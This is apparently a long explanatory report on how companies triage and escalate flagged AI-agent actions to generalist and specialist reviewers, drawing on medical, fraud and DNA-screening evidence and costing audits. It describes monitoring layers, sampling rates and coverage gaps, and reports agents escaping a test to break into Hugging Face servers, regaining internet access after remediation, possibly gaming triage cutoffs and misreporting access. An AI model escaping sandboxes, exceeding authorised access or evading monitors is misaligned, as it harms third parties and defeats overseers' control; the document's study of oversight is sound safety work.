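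Deadlines can change the order even when the totals stay the same. Suppose the agent in A will send the file's contents to an outside address in 20 minutes. Under the per-minute order, the reviewer finishes C after 20 minutes and A after 35, which is too late. If the reviewer starts with A, they finish it before the contents are sent, and C is delayed by only 15 minutes.

If B's agent will enter the customer's network in 90 minutes, a 120-minute audit will finish too late even if it starts now, so the team has to pause the agent before reviewing it. Pausing removes the deadline but delays the agent's work, which is usually easier to manage. When there is a deadline, the team has to both reach a verdict and carry out the remedy in time, as the slow end to OpenAI's September incident showed.

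Reversibility matters just as much. A company can't make leaked data secret again. If B's agent were about to delete files that the company could restore from a backup, the harm might be 5 units instead of 100. B's expected harm would then be 0.1, and B would come last whether the reviewer sorted by score, expected harm or expected harm per minute.

An audit done after the harm has happened can still help the company work out whom to notify, which passwords to replace and which other agents might do the same thing. Most of that value remains after a day's delay, so it makes sense to queue finished runs separately from live ones. The exception is a finished run that left something active, such as a stolen password that still works.

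### Evidence from medicine

No comparable trial of triage for flagged AI agents seems to exist, but medicine offers good evidence that sorting by an AI score can save expert time. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard.

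In the other group, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That works out to 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, or 45% fewer. Sánchez (2026) reviews the trial's results in *Augmentation or erosion?* and reports a measured fall in workload of 44.2%. Radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group.

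The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Finding more cancers at screening would be less impressive if the screening missed others.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
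| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that AI-supported reading met the trial's target of being no more than 20% worse than standard practice on interval cancers, which is a strong result for a method that used a little over half the reading time. The announcement of the results on the news site ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presents the interval cancer figures as a 12% reduction. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

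The software both sorted the mammograms and helped the radiologists read them, so its help with reading may explain more of the extra cancers found than the sorting does. The meaning of the cut-off at 10 also depends on the software version. When researchers tested two versions on Norwegian data, the older one, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. A team that updates its watchdog would similarly have to recheck its triage rule.

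Some of MASAI's success does not carry over to AI agents. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the score decided only whether a second one did. In the running example, no human reviews more than half of the flags or any of the unflagged actions. Cancer is also about a thousand times as common among the women screened as dangerous actions are in the example. Missed cancers tend to cause symptoms, which allowed the trial to count them, but missed sabotage may never be discovered. Finally, tumours do not adapt to the triage rule, whereas an agent that learned how its reviewers sort flags might adjust its actions to score just below the cutoff.

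*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to the flag queue, in which alerts can outnumber the people who respond to them. It simulated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. One physician assistant covers about 200 patients during an eight-hour shift and can check only some of them. The simulation counted a success only if a patient who needed treatment got it before the shift ended.

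Hospitals often set the alert threshold from the model's accuracy alone and leave it fixed. In the simulation, fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the successes that the best threshold achieved. A hospital would need about 67% more staff time to make up the difference. Fixed thresholds produced too few alerts when staff had time to spare. When staff were busy, patients who didn't need treatment took places that sicker patients needed.

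The study also compared two prediction models by their *AUC*, a standard measure of ranking. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. One model had an AUC of 0.826 and the other 0.806. Yet when staff could check only 10 to 30 of the 200 patients, the model with the lower AUC found 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more. This can happen because the AUC depends on the whole ranking, including patients the staff will never check. A company choosing between watchdogs should similarly compare how many dangerous actions each one puts among the 480 flags that its reviewers will open.

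These results depend on a clinical collaborator's estimate of how much an alert changes what staff do, and on the main simulation's assumption that staff choose at random among the patients competing for attention. When Chan and colleagues modelled staff who worked strictly from the highest score down, the best threshold could be so low that it flagged everyone. A team that sorts its flags by score can therefore set its monitor to a lower threshold than a team that opens flags as they arrive, because the extra flags join the bottom of the queue.

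### If the harm estimates are guesses

One objection to ranking by expected harm is that nobody knows the harm. The 100 units for flag B are an estimate, and two sensible people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. The watchdog's score is at least based on reading what the agent did.

But ranking by score also involves a guess about harm, because it gives the same order as ranking by expected harm with the same harm assigned to every flag. That guess is poor when one flag concerns a break-in and another an unauthorised look at a file. The table shows what happens to the three flags as B's harm changes.

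| B's harm | By score | By expected harm | Per minute | Best use of 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, C, B | C, A, B | C, A, B | C and A |
| 50 | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | B |
| 100 | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | B |
| 200 | A, C, B | B, C, A | B, C, A | B |

The score order puts B last however large its harm is. The expected-harm order puts B first once its harm passes 25, and the per-minute order does so once it passes 150. With the 120-minute budget, the decision to audit B depends only on whether its harm is above 40. The team's estimate of 100 could be two and a half times too high without changing that decision, so it needs much less precision than the objection suggests.

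The two possible mistakes also differ in size. If the team believes B's harm is 100 and it is actually 10, auditing B covers 0.2 units instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.6. If the team ignores harm and reviews A and C when B's harm is actually 1,000, it covers 0.8 units instead of 20, a loss of 19.2. Overestimating B can never lose more than the 0.8 units in A and C, while the loss from underestimating B has no limit.

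This argument is weaker for a long queue than for three flags. Sorting a thousand flags by estimated harm brings the most overestimated ones to the top. If the team rates 1 flag in 100 far too high, about ten flags a week go to the front that don't belong there. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take the generalists two and a half hours, which is tolerable. If they all needed the cybersecurity specialist, they would take 20 of that person's 40 hours. And if someone assigns enormous harm to every flag that mentions a virus, the reviewers may never open any others.

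Platforms have found ways to limit the influence of their estimates. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) reports that Meta has multiplied a post's severity by its predicted future views plus a constant. The constant gives a severe post some priority even if the model predicts that nobody will see it. The price in Gocmen and colleagues' method does the opposite by capping how much a prediction of huge future harm can count. But that cap relies on a reviewer being able to step in later, so a team that applied it to an irreversible action would be treating a catastrophe as no worse than the cap.

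A few broad levels of harm, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, are probably as much detail as anyone can justify for flagged agents. Reviewers can agree in advance on a level for each kind of action, which is easier than estimating harm for every flag, and correct any levels that audits and incidents show to be wrong. They can also re-sort the flags after moving uncertain levels up or down by one. Flags that stay near the top either way should go first. If a flag's place depends heavily on its level, spending a few minutes checking what the agent could actually reach may be more useful than fully auditing another flag.

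## Passing cases from generalists to specialists

Even when triage puts the right flag at the front of the queue, the reviewer who opens it may not be able to judge it. A generalist can probably tell in 15 minutes whether an agent had permission to edit a test file, but may have no idea whether its change to a lab protocol is routine or alarming. A biologist would know, but the biologist in the running example has time for only 10 cases a week.

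Organizations commonly arrange reviewers in *escalation tiers*, levels of review where each case is either closed or passed to a more expensive level. A tier is defined by the evidence its reviewers see, the decisions they can make, and the rule for when they must pass a case on. Generalist reviewers might see the transcript and the agent's permissions, be able to close a flag or pause the agent, and have to pass on any case they can't settle in 15 minutes. If the company no longer lets them close biology flags, they become a different tier, even though they are the same people.

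Cases can move to a specialist because they are hard or because of their subject. Under *escalation by difficulty*, a generalist reads each case first and passes it on if it proves too hard. Under *routing by subject*, every biology case goes to the biologist, including the trivial ones, and nobody has to read a case closely before sending it. Many teams use both methods, but the methods fail in different ways. Escalation fails when the generalist doesn't notice that a case is hard, and routing can overload the specialist with easy cases.

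### What a chain of reviewers gains and loses

Suppose triage works perfectly, so all four dangerous flags are among the 480 that the generalists open, and the generalists pass on 10% of the 480, including 90% of the dangerous ones. The specialists then receive 48 cases, of which 3.6 on average are dangerous. Precision rises from 0.8% to 7.5%. In general, a tier that passes on a share g of the dangerous flags and a share e of all flags multiplies precision by g/e, which here is nine. Specialists therefore find nine times as many dangerous flags per hour in these cases as they would in unscreened flags.

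The price is that each tier loses some of the dangerous cases. If the watchdog catches a share w of dangerous actions, the generalists pass on a share g of those, and the specialists recognise a share s of what reaches them, then

overall catch rate = w × g × s = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.648

Of every five dangerous actions, the watchdog flags 4 on average, the generalists pass 3.6 of those to the specialists, and the specialists recognise 3.24. Although both groups are right about 90% of the dangerous cases they see, the company still misses more than a third of the attacks. If the generalists picked their 480 flags at random, the company would catch about 31% of attacks.

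Each tier's rate has to be measured on the cases that reach it, and an average can hide a low rate in one domain. Suppose nine-tenths of the dangerous flags concern cybersecurity, where the generalists pass on 95%, and one-tenth concern biology, where they pass on 45%. Their average is 90%, but the overall catch rate for biology is 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.90, or 0.324, which is half the 0.648 calculated from the average.

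Adding more tiers lowers the overall catch rate further. A third tier of people who also recognise 90% of the attacks they see would reduce it from 0.648 to 0.583. To catch 90% of attacks with a watchdog and two tiers of people, each of the three would need a catch rate of about 96.5%.

Miss rates multiply in the company's favour when each safeguard can stop an attack by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this kind of defence in depth, which combines alignment, isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If two independent safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. A review chain saves expert time, but it shouldn't count as several layers of protection, because a single tier can let an attack through by closing the flag.

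### One queue overflows while another has room

The figure of 0.648 also assumes that a specialist has time for every case the generalists pass on, but the 48 cases divide unevenly between fields.

| Field | Cases passed on per week | Specialist slots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 34 | 20 | 14 cases nobody reads |
| Biology | 5 | 10 | 5 slots unused |
| Other fields | 9 | 0 | 9 cases with no specialist |

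There are 48 cases for 30 slots, but 23 cases go unread rather than 18 because the biologist can't take over an intrusion case. If the cybersecurity specialist picks 20 of the 34 cases at random, the overall catch rate in that field falls from 0.648 to 0.38. The shortage of slots accounts for more of the missed dangerous cases than the specialist's mistakes do.

The generalists could pass on fewer cybersecurity cases. If cutting the number to 20 lowered their catch rate from 90% to 75%, the overall rate would be 0.54, still much better than 0.38. This works only if they can tell which cases are more worrying. For the nine cases in other fields, the generalists have to decide themselves, stop the agent, or find someone outside the team. How readily a tier passes cases on should therefore depend on how many cases the next tier can handle in each field.

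### The layers OpenAI uses

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a working system built on the same principle, with four automated layers that run before people become involved. The table draws on the accounts in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) and in *OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

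| Layer | What it sees | What it may decide | What makes it pass a case on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Whether to flag the activity | A worrying pattern, or selection in a random 5% |
| 1: model reviewer | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | Whether the case needs investigating | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or manipulated evaluations |
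| 2: investigating agents | The agent's wider history, the purpose of the test, and results of code the investigator runs | What happened and, for some work, whether to alert people | Suspicion that survives the fuller reading |
| 3: cross-check, for sensitive work | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | Whether to alert people | Evidence that someone may need to step in |

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. It takes little compute to run, and OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. Each later layer uses more resources and has access to more information. The last layer addresses a problem that Anthropic's investigators met. A transcript alone may not show whether an agent reached a real outside system, but a network log often can.

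Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. This adds little to the catch rate, which would rise only from 80% to 81% if the probes caught 80% of dangerous actions. The sample is mainly useful for revealing what the probes miss, as a random audit would. But a model rather than a person reads the sample, so misbehaviour that both the probes and the model miss stays hidden.

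Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). That traffic included the incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. A single bad transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected at that rate, compared with 1 in 20 at a 5% rate.

OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator at layer 2. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an agent escaping its isolated environment. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate threat. Dividing cases by purpose keeps an interesting but harmless case from competing with an emergency. It doesn't match cases to experts in the relevant field, however. NDTV Profit says the urgent alerts go to OpenAI's security and training teams, who would presumably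 still need a biologist for a biology case.

Some traffic skips layer 0. Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the reinforcement learning runs that train OpenAI's most advanced models go straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes" without elaborating. Skipping the layer removes one factor from the multiplication, but the more expensive reviewer then has to run on all of this traffic.

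The version for outside customers doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the system can pause a conversation, the user reviews it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Customers often know better than OpenAI whether they authorised an action, but they may have no one who can judge a biology case, and sometimes their own instructions will be the problem. The monitoring also covers only some of the ways customers can connect to the models, and OpenAI's promises not to retain certain customers' data can limit the context available.

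The performance figures come from OpenAI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed cybersecurity test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour through its new monitors and reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because it used the incident that prompted the expansion. The response times from September's chatbot incident were measured in a real incident, but they also come from OpenAI.

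Diario TI adds that OpenAI gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot multiply the layers' catch rates together as in the running example. OpenAI does say that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two sibling models, partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol. The layers cannot catch activity that never enters the chain, and OpenAI acknowledges that the July incident began in evaluations where these monitors were not running.

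### Assigning each case to the person most likely to be right

Tiers fix in advance who reads which cases. A more flexible method, called *learning to defer*, estimates how likely each person is to judge a particular case correctly and divides the cases accordingly. Early versions ignored workload, so if one expert was the most likely to be right on every case, the method would assign that expert all of them.

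Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this with a method called DeCCaF. Most of them work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and their cases are applications to open a bank account. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. A second model uses the application's details and an expert's identity to estimate the probability that the expert would decide correctly. The second model learns from the whole team's past decisions and needs only one expert's decision per case, which is all that most companies have.

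The cost function counts the two kinds of mistake differently:

average cost = (λ × honest applications rejected + frauds accepted) / number of cases

Here λ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In the main setting λ is 0.057, so one missed fraud costs as much as about 17.5 wrongly rejected customers. During training, DeCCaF weights each past case by the cost of getting it wrong, which pushes both models to be most accurate where mistakes cost the most.

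Finally, an optimiser assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work. Let pᵢⱼ be the estimated probability that expert j judges case i correctly, let aᵢⱼ be 1 if case i goes to expert j and 0 otherwise, and let Hⱼ be the number of cases that expert j can take. The optimiser chooses the assignments to

maximise Σ pᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1 for every case and Σᵢ aᵢⱼ = Hⱼ for every expert

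The classifier counts as one more decision-maker. The first condition is that every case goes to exactly one decision-maker. The second is that each expert receives exactly their set workload, though a company can change that amount to a maximum.

An invented example shows why assigning the batch together helps. A specialist has time for one of two waiting cases, and a generalist will take the other. On case X, the specialist would be right 95% of the time and the generalist 90%. On case Y, the specialist would be right 90% of the time and the generalist 55%. If the specialist takes X, where they are most accurate, the team can expect 1.50 correct verdicts. If the specialist takes Y, it can expect 1.80. The specialist should therefore take the case where they improve most on the generalist's accuracy.

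For flagged agents, the constraint should be measured in hours rather than cases, because a specialist's case takes eight times as long as a generalist's. The penalty for a mistake should also vary from flag to flag, because some mistakes do more harm than others.

#### The fraud experiment

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public data set of a million bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, with its false alarm rate set to either 5% or 15%. Nine analysts and the classifier then split the alerts in equal or slightly unequal shares. One rival method assigned alerts at random. Another trained a separate model for each expert and sent each alert to the expert with the highest estimate among those who still had capacity. The table shows the average cost per 100 cases, comparable only within a row.

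| Alert model's false alarm rate | False alarms as costly as one miss | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate model per expert | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

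Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the alternatives in five of the six settings. The comparison in the first row was inconclusive, with DeCCaF beating random assignment in only 56% of the 25 test variations.

The analysts, however, were synthetic. The researchers simulated their decisions by flipping the correct answer for each application with a probability that depended on the application's details and the alert score. The analysts' mistakes therefore followed a pattern in data that DeCCaF also had. A real analyst's mistakes depend on tiredness, whom they can ask, and what they know about a customer, none of which appears in the data. The experiment is decent evidence that the optimiser makes good use of predictable mistakes, but it doesn't show whether real analysts' mistakes are predictable.

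The two rows where a miss counts as much as 88 false alarms are the closest to flagged AI actions. There, the estimates of expert accuracy were no better than chance at ranking which cases an expert would get right. DeCCaF still did well in one of those rows, perhaps by choosing sensibly which cases to leave to the classifier. The estimates probably failed partly because there were too few missed frauds to learn from. In that setting, with the alert model's false alarm rate at 5%, missed frauds made up 0.3% of the analysts' decisions, or about nine of the 2,900 in each analyst's training history.

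A team auditing AI agents would have even less to learn from. If the generalists in the running example together open all four dangerous flags each week and miss 10%, each of them makes about five such mistakes a year, and usually nobody finds out. The team would have to mix known dangerous cases into the queue to learn which kinds each generalist misses.

Alves and colleagues also warn that their method could make good experts look bad, because the best analyst's error rate goes up if they get all the hardest cases. They suggest occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies fresh training data. A company that judges its specialists by their error rates on escalated cases has the same problem.

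### The dispute over tiers

Security operations centres have long argued about dividing analysts into tiers. In the classic arrangement, described in Intezer's *SOC Tiers Explained*, tier 1 analysts monitor and sort alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate further, and tier 3 analysts handle forensics and serious incidents. Intezer, which sells security software, justifies the tiers by arguing that alerts require different levels of skill, so each should go to the least expensive tier that can handle it. For example, a phishing email that an employee reports requires much less skill than signs of malicious code in the memory of a server that controls a whole network.

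In the running example, the two specialists could open 30 of the 1,004 flags without generalists. If they picked at random, they would expect to open about 0.12 dangerous ones a week. With generalists who also pick at random, about 1.7 dangerous cases a week reach the specialists' queues, though the specialists don't read all of them. Generalists help less as the watchdog's ranking improves, and with a perfect ranking the specialists wouldn't need them.

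The most serious argument against tiers is that a generalist may close the cases that need a specialist. When cases are escalated by difficulty, generalists have to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. An agent's order of lab materials might worry a virologist but look like ordinary purchasing to a generalist, who would close it confidently. In the earlier study of working security analysts, confidence did not track how well the analysts could explain their verdicts, which suggests that a rule like "pass it on if you're unsure" will miss many of these cases.

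The model's origin makes this worse. CISO Platform's *New Paper* quotes a paper by Google and the consultancy Deloitte that traces the tiers to the IT help desk. Help desk customers call again if their problem isn't solved, so wrongly closed cases tend to get reopened, but no customer calls back to report that an attack was wrongly dismissed.

Critics also object to the handovers. *From detection to resolution*, an opinion piece in London Loves Business, argues that each one loses time, context and accountability. *Tear Down The Tiered Analyst System In The SOC*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, adds that analysts get no real sense of accomplishment if they never follow an alert from triage to closure. Forrester wants every analyst to handle alerts from start to finish, and says it has seen this succeed in large enterprises and security vendors.

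MSSP Alert's *Going tierless* describes a similar design in which junior analysts manage whole incidents and senior analysts help when needed. It claims that this improves retention and speeds up responses, but concedes that tiers may be more efficient at scale and that new analysts need significantly more training without them. Tiers may also come back unofficially. SuperSOC, a podcast hosted by the head of a company that sells AI for security operations, discusses the risk of "shadow tiering", which presumably means that the same few people end up with the hard cases.

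All of this comes from vendors, consultants and commentators, several of whom sell something that fits their argument. No one appears to have compared how many planted attacks a centre caught before and after it dropped its tiers. The claims about morale and handovers are plausible, but the evidence is too weak to put a number on them.

The case for dropping tiers also depends on all the work belonging to one field. A junior security analyst can learn to handle whole intrusions by working beside a senior one, but a generalist will not become a virologist by working beside one for a few months. Dropping tiers could therefore make sense within a cybersecurity team that reviews AI agents, but the company would still need a way to get biology cases to a biologist. Deloitte's *Future of the SOC*, the paper written with Google, argues for organising people by skills instead of tiers, which in practice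 looks a lot like routing by subject.

### Sending some cases straight to a specialist

If generalists close cases they don't understand, the obvious remedy is to keep those cases from them. In the running example, suppose the generalists pass on 10% of flags in every field. The 480 flags they open then include about 340 in cybersecurity, 50 in biology and 90 in other fields.

Sending all 50 biology flags straight to the biologist would take 100 hours, and the biologist has 20. The biologist would therefore read the 10 with the highest priority, and the other 40 would get no review. The biologist recognises 90% of the dangerous cases they read under either route, so direct routing catches more only if the ranking puts a larger share of the dangerous biology flags in the top 10 than the generalists would have passed on. The ranking would have to be excellent if the generalists pass on 90%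 of those flags, but a mediocre one might be enough if they pass on 45%.

The generalists pass on only about five biology cases a week, so the biologist can use the unused slots to review the five highest-ranked flags directly. Suppose those five contain 30% of the dangerous biology flags, and the generalists pass on 45% of the rest. The share of dangerous biology flags that the biologist recognises then rises from about 41% to 55%, with no extra specialist hours. If the generalists pass on 90%, the share still rises slightly, from 81% to 84%.

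Cybersecurity has no unused slots, so every flag sent directly to the specialist takes the slot of a case that a generalist has already screened. A screened case is nine times as likely to be dangerous as an unscreened one. A category of flags should therefore go directly to the specialist only if its expected harm is at least nine times that of an average cybersecurity flag. On the earlier scale of harm levels (1, 10, 100 and 1,000), a category one level above the average just qualifies if it is equally likely to be dangerous. Theft of the company's own model might be one such category. Sending the specialist every flag that mentions a password would only make the queue longer.

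A company can also have generalists prepare cases and leave the verdict to a specialist. The generalist would look up who authorised the work and what the agent could reach. This removes the generalist's mistakes from the multiplication, and good preparation might shorten the specialist's two hours. But a specialist still has to decide every case, so the company has enough specialist time to do this only for narrow categories.

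The company has to measure g for each field to know which categories need this treatment, and checking closed cases is a slow way to do it. The running example has about 22 dangerous biology flags a year. If the generalists wrongly close 55% of them, that is 12 mistakes among roughly 2,300 closed cases. A biologist who spent all five unused slots each week rereading randomly chosen closed cases would find about one of these mistakes a year. The company would learn much more about g, and much sooner, by mixing 20 known dangerous biology cases into the generalists' queue.

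Direct routing also depends on the subject label, which the watchdog usually assigns. If an agent describes its work on a toxin as cleaning up a spreadsheet, the flag may go to the generalists as an ordinary data task. The generalists therefore need the power to send any case to a specialist, whatever its label, and enough training to recognize protein sequences in a spreadsheet.

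## Why biology and cybersecurity experts are scarce and costly

The cybersecurity specialist in the running example has 34 cases a week and time for 20. AI companies can afford to hire another, since an extra audit costs a few hundred dollars at ordinary salaries, which is trivial next to what they spend on computing. But the right expert also has to be available when the case arrives, and the company has to be willing to show them the evidence, and spending more solves those problems much more slowly.

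### What a specialist can judge

A biologist mostly has to decide whether material gives someone real help towards causing harm, beyond what textbooks and published papers already offer. A generalist can see that a transcript mentions a dangerous virus, but much of the alarming text may be standard undergraduate material. A dull exchange about why an experiment keeps failing could be far more useful to an attacker if it concerns a step where most people get stuck. The biologist also has to check whether the advice is correct, since bad advice may set an attacker back. These judgments require knowledge of the literature and a sense of which steps are hard in practice, which usually comes from working in a lab.

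A cybersecurity specialist has to decide whether activity is authorised testing or an intrusion. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes how OpenAI had told the model under test to behave like a hacker before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The model's assignment covered attacks on the test's own targets, but not the use of the same techniques on Hugging Face. Even with the full record, it can be hard to tell whether access was authorised. OpenAI says it sometimes notifies an organisation without knowing whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

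The specialist also has to work out whether an exploit (a technique for abusing a software flaw) works. An agent may report that it has gained access when it has only reached an error page, so the specialist checks the server's records or repeats the attempt on an isolated copy of the server.

Judging whether a repair works can be just as difficult. According to OpenAI's timeline of the July incident, heavy agent activity knocked out Artifactory, an internal service for storing software, on 4 July. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access, but the timeline shows the agents regaining internet access through it that same day. A generalist could easily have treated the outage as a maintenance problem.

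Some cases need more than one kind of expert. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident as mainly a security issue, but later concluded that the models had broken in because they resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A case like this needs an intrusion analyst to establish how the models got in and someone who studies model behaviour to explain why they tried.

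### Pay and supply

The best official US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs its own survey of jobs and wages. The table combines the bureau's *Information Security Analysts* with its figures for microbiologists, as quoted by the University of Florida. The number of microbiologist jobs comes from an older edition of the bureau's *Microbiologists*.

| | Information security analysts | Microbiologists |
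|---|---|---|
| Median pay | $129,180 | $87,990 |
| Jobs | 192,900 (2025) | 20,700 (2024) |
| Projected job growth, 2025–35 | 21% | 6% |
| Projected openings per year | 14,100 | about 1,500 |

Each occupation includes far more people than could audit a flagged agent. Many security analysts spend their time maintaining firewalls or writing recovery plans, and some microbiologists study algae. Both jobs usually require only a bachelor's degree to enter, and few people with only that degree could judge whether a piece of virology advice removes a real obstacle. The pay figures for analysts also leave out the self-employed, including the independent consultants a company might hire for a difficult case.

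Microbiologists are scarcer than security analysts but earn less, because their pay reflects what hospitals, universities and manufacturers offer for ordinary work. An AI company that needs a virologist with the right experience should expect to offer well above median pay.

ISC2, a membership body that sells cybersecurity certifications, runs the best-known survey of the cybersecurity workforce. Its 2024 study estimated a worldwide shortage of about 4.8 million workers. That estimate deserves some scepticism, because ISC2 benefits from a perceived shortage and because it counts the people organisations say they need, whether or not they can afford to hire them.

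Another problem is that the need for security analysts could grow much faster than their number. The bureau projects job growth of 21% over ten years, or about 2% a year. If the cases needing an analyst grew by 30% a year, as in Naito's earlier example, there would be almost 14 times as many after a decade. The projection is a forecast of jobs, not a limit on them, but a company that hired many analysts quickly would mostly take them from other employers.

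### The cost of one audit

A salary becomes a cost per audit in three steps. The employer's overhead goes on top, the total is divided by the hours the specialist spends on cases, and the result is multiplied by the hours per case:

cost per audit = salary × (1 + overhead) ÷ case hours per year × hours per case

Suppose overhead adds 40% for benefits, payroll taxes, equipment and management. Suppose also that 1,600 of the year's 2,080 paid hours go to cases, with the rest going to leave, training and meetings. The two hours per case come from the running example.

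| | Median security analyst | Analyst at the start of the top tenth | Median microbiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $129,180 | $199,850 | $87,990 |
| With 40% overhead | $180,852 | $279,790 | $123,186 |
| Per case hour | $113 | $175 | $77 |
| Per two-hour audit | $226 | $350 | $154 |

The cost per audit depends most on how much of the year an analyst spends on cases. If meetings and other duties left the median analyst only 1,040 hours for cases, each audit would cost $348.

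An audit that clears a harmless agent costs as much as one that catches an attack. In the running example, 7.5% of the cases that generalists pass on are dangerous, and specialists recognise 90% of those. Specialists therefore need about 15 audits to recognise one dangerous case, which costs about $3,350 in analyst time. Without the generalists' screening, the cost would be about nine times higher, or $30,000. These figures exclude the generalists' wages, which would have to be very high to cancel the saving.

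Two hours per case may also be too low. In OpenAI's 2026 review of past agent activity, staff take between 45 minutes and several days on each suspicious case, according to *50 петабайт улик* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. At the median analyst's rate, 45 minutes costs $85 and three eight-hour days cost about $2,700. Someone who needs a full day per case can finish five a week, a quarter of what the example assumes.

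### How DNA suppliers use their biologists

Companies that make DNA to order have had a similar problem for years. They have to decide whether the genetic sequence a customer orders could help someone build something dangerous. Companies that follow the industry's common screening protocol use software to compare each order with sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and they also check who the customer is.

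When a DNA order matches a dangerous pathogen, a person with training in biology reviews it and spends most of the time working out what the match means. Related organisms share many genes, so the match can be in a stretch of DNA that plays no part in causing disease. If the match looks worrying, the reviewer asks who the customer is, what the DNA is for and whether the customer's institution has approved the work. The supplier can refuse the order, and can contact the authorities if the answers don't make sense.

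The cost of screening per order depends on the share of orders flagged and the time per review. As an invented example, suppose a supplier receives 1,000 orders a week and flags 2% of them, and a microbiologist on the median salary spends half an hour on each flagged order. The 20 reviews take 10 hours and cost $770, which is $38.50 per flagged order or 77 cents per order overall. Software that halved the false alarms would save at most half of that money. But if the price of making DNA fell and the reviewer's wage did not, screening would take up a growing share of each sale, and suppliers that skipped it would have a growing price advantage.

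DNA screening is easier than auditing an agent in two ways. The supplier holds each order until a reviewer approves it, and a day's delay usually does little damage. The reviewer also answers a fairly narrow question about a physical product with a known sequence. A biologist auditing an agent may have to judge pages of advice, some of it correct, after the user has already received it.

The comparison still suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Software compares sequences, a biologist interprets the matches, and checking the customer settles many cases that biology alone cannot. An AI company could similarly have someone check who a user is and whether their institution approved the work before sending the case to a biologist.

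### What half a million dollars a day pays for

OpenAI's review of past agent activity is an example of a surge in cybersecurity work. The company is searching about 50 petabytes of records for cases in which its agents changed websites, got around access controls, or used passwords and other credentials. Antipov puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day and says the work uses about 7,000 Nvidia processors.

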